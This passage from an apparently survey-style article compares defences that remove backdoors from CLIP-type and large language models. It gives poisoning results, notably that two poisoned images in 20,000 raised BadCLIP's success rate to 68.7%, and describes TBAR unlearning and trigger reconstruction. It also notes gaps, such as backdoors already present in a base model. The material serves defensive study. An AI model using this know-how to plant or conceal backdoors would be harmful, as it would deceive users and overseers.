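For BadVision, accuracy was 59.8% with 1,000 images and 60.4% with 20,000, so a defender would see little sign that the smaller set had failed. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's success rate to 19.0%, and adding two raised it to 68.7%. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so this contamination would be just as hard to notice.

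Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, use much less data, but of a different kind. Their method, TBAR, relies on task arithmetic, which treats what a model learns in fine-tuning as a direction in the space of its weights. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on more triggered examples, which strengthens the backdoor, and then moves the weights the opposite way:

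τ = θ_t − θ_b

θ_new = θ_b − α · τ

Here θ_b stands for the backdoored model's weights, θ_t for its weights after the extra training, and α for how far to move.

TBAR used 1,500 examples, whereas the defences that fine-tune on clean data used 100,000. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this a saving of two orders of magnitude, though the ratio is about 67. The 1,500 examples all contain the attacker's trigger, so the saving applies to a defender who already knows the trigger. It doesn't show that 1,500 clean examples would be enough. The researchers also used 5,000 labelled images to choose α.

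When the trigger was known, TBAR reduced the success rate of all four attacks on a large version of CLIP to below 0.2%. On the same model, the best defence that fine-tunes on clean data left the BadCLIP attack with a 73.6% success rate. Plain unlearning on the same triggered examples that TBAR used reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 0.02%, slightly lower than TBAR's 0.14%, but in other tests accuracy often fell sharply when the unlearning ran too long.

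When the defender doesn't know the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues first reconstruct one with DECREE, a detection method that uses clean images. They increase α until the reconstructed trigger stops working, then continue for about ten more steps unless accuracy falls too far. On a smaller CLIP model, this cut attack success to below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points. On the larger model, BadNets still worked 15.3% of the time. They have no result for BadCLIP because DECREE can't detect it.

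### What "no prior knowledge" leaves out

| Method | Examples it uses | Models it uses | Trigger known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim's signature | Public instructions for six pairs, plus about 200 clean examples | The victim and twelve models trained from it | No |
| Locphylax | Examples for planting triggers and for recovery | The victim | No |
| Lethe | 5% to 10% of the task's training data | The victim and a clean model trained from its base | No |
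| ProtoPurify | Public datasets, used in advance | The victim, its base model and clean and backdoored pairs | No |
| OrthoPurify | 64 clean examples | The victim and the pretrained weights | No |
| GARD | 20,000 clean labelled images | The victim | No |
| TBAR, known trigger | 1,500 triggered examples, plus labelled images for choosing α | The victim | Yes |
| TBAR, unknown trigger | Clean images, some labelled | The victim | No, but the defender must reconstruct one |

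In these papers, "no prior knowledge" mainly means that the defender doesn't know the trigger; all the methods still need data at some stage. Li and Kim also do without an outside clean model, but they need text for training. ProtoPurify comes closest to a data-free repair, because the defender needs only weights once the prototypes are ready, but someone must first train many models on public data and repeat this for each new base model.

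OrthoPurify, ProtoPurify and Lethe assume that the base model is clean. OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify edit only the difference between the suspect model and its base, so they can't remove a backdoor that the base already contains. Lethe would train its clean model from the same compromised base. Li and Kim's method doesn't make this assumption, though their experiments also plant backdoors by fine-tuning.

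The tests cover a fairly narrow range of models and attacks. Li and Kim used language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ProtoPurify was tested on models with 7 and 8 billion, and OrthoPurify on models with 4 to 13 billion. The attacks are still more varied than those on image classifiers, and include triggers based on topics or combinations of words, as well as direct edits to the weights.

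The target behaviours are often simple. In OrthoPurify's main tests, every attack made the model produce the phrase "you have been hacked lol", and an attack counted as successful only if the reply contained it. Yang and colleagues also removed a backdoor with three different target phrases, but a fixed phrase is much easier to check for than a subtle bias or a security flaw in generated code.
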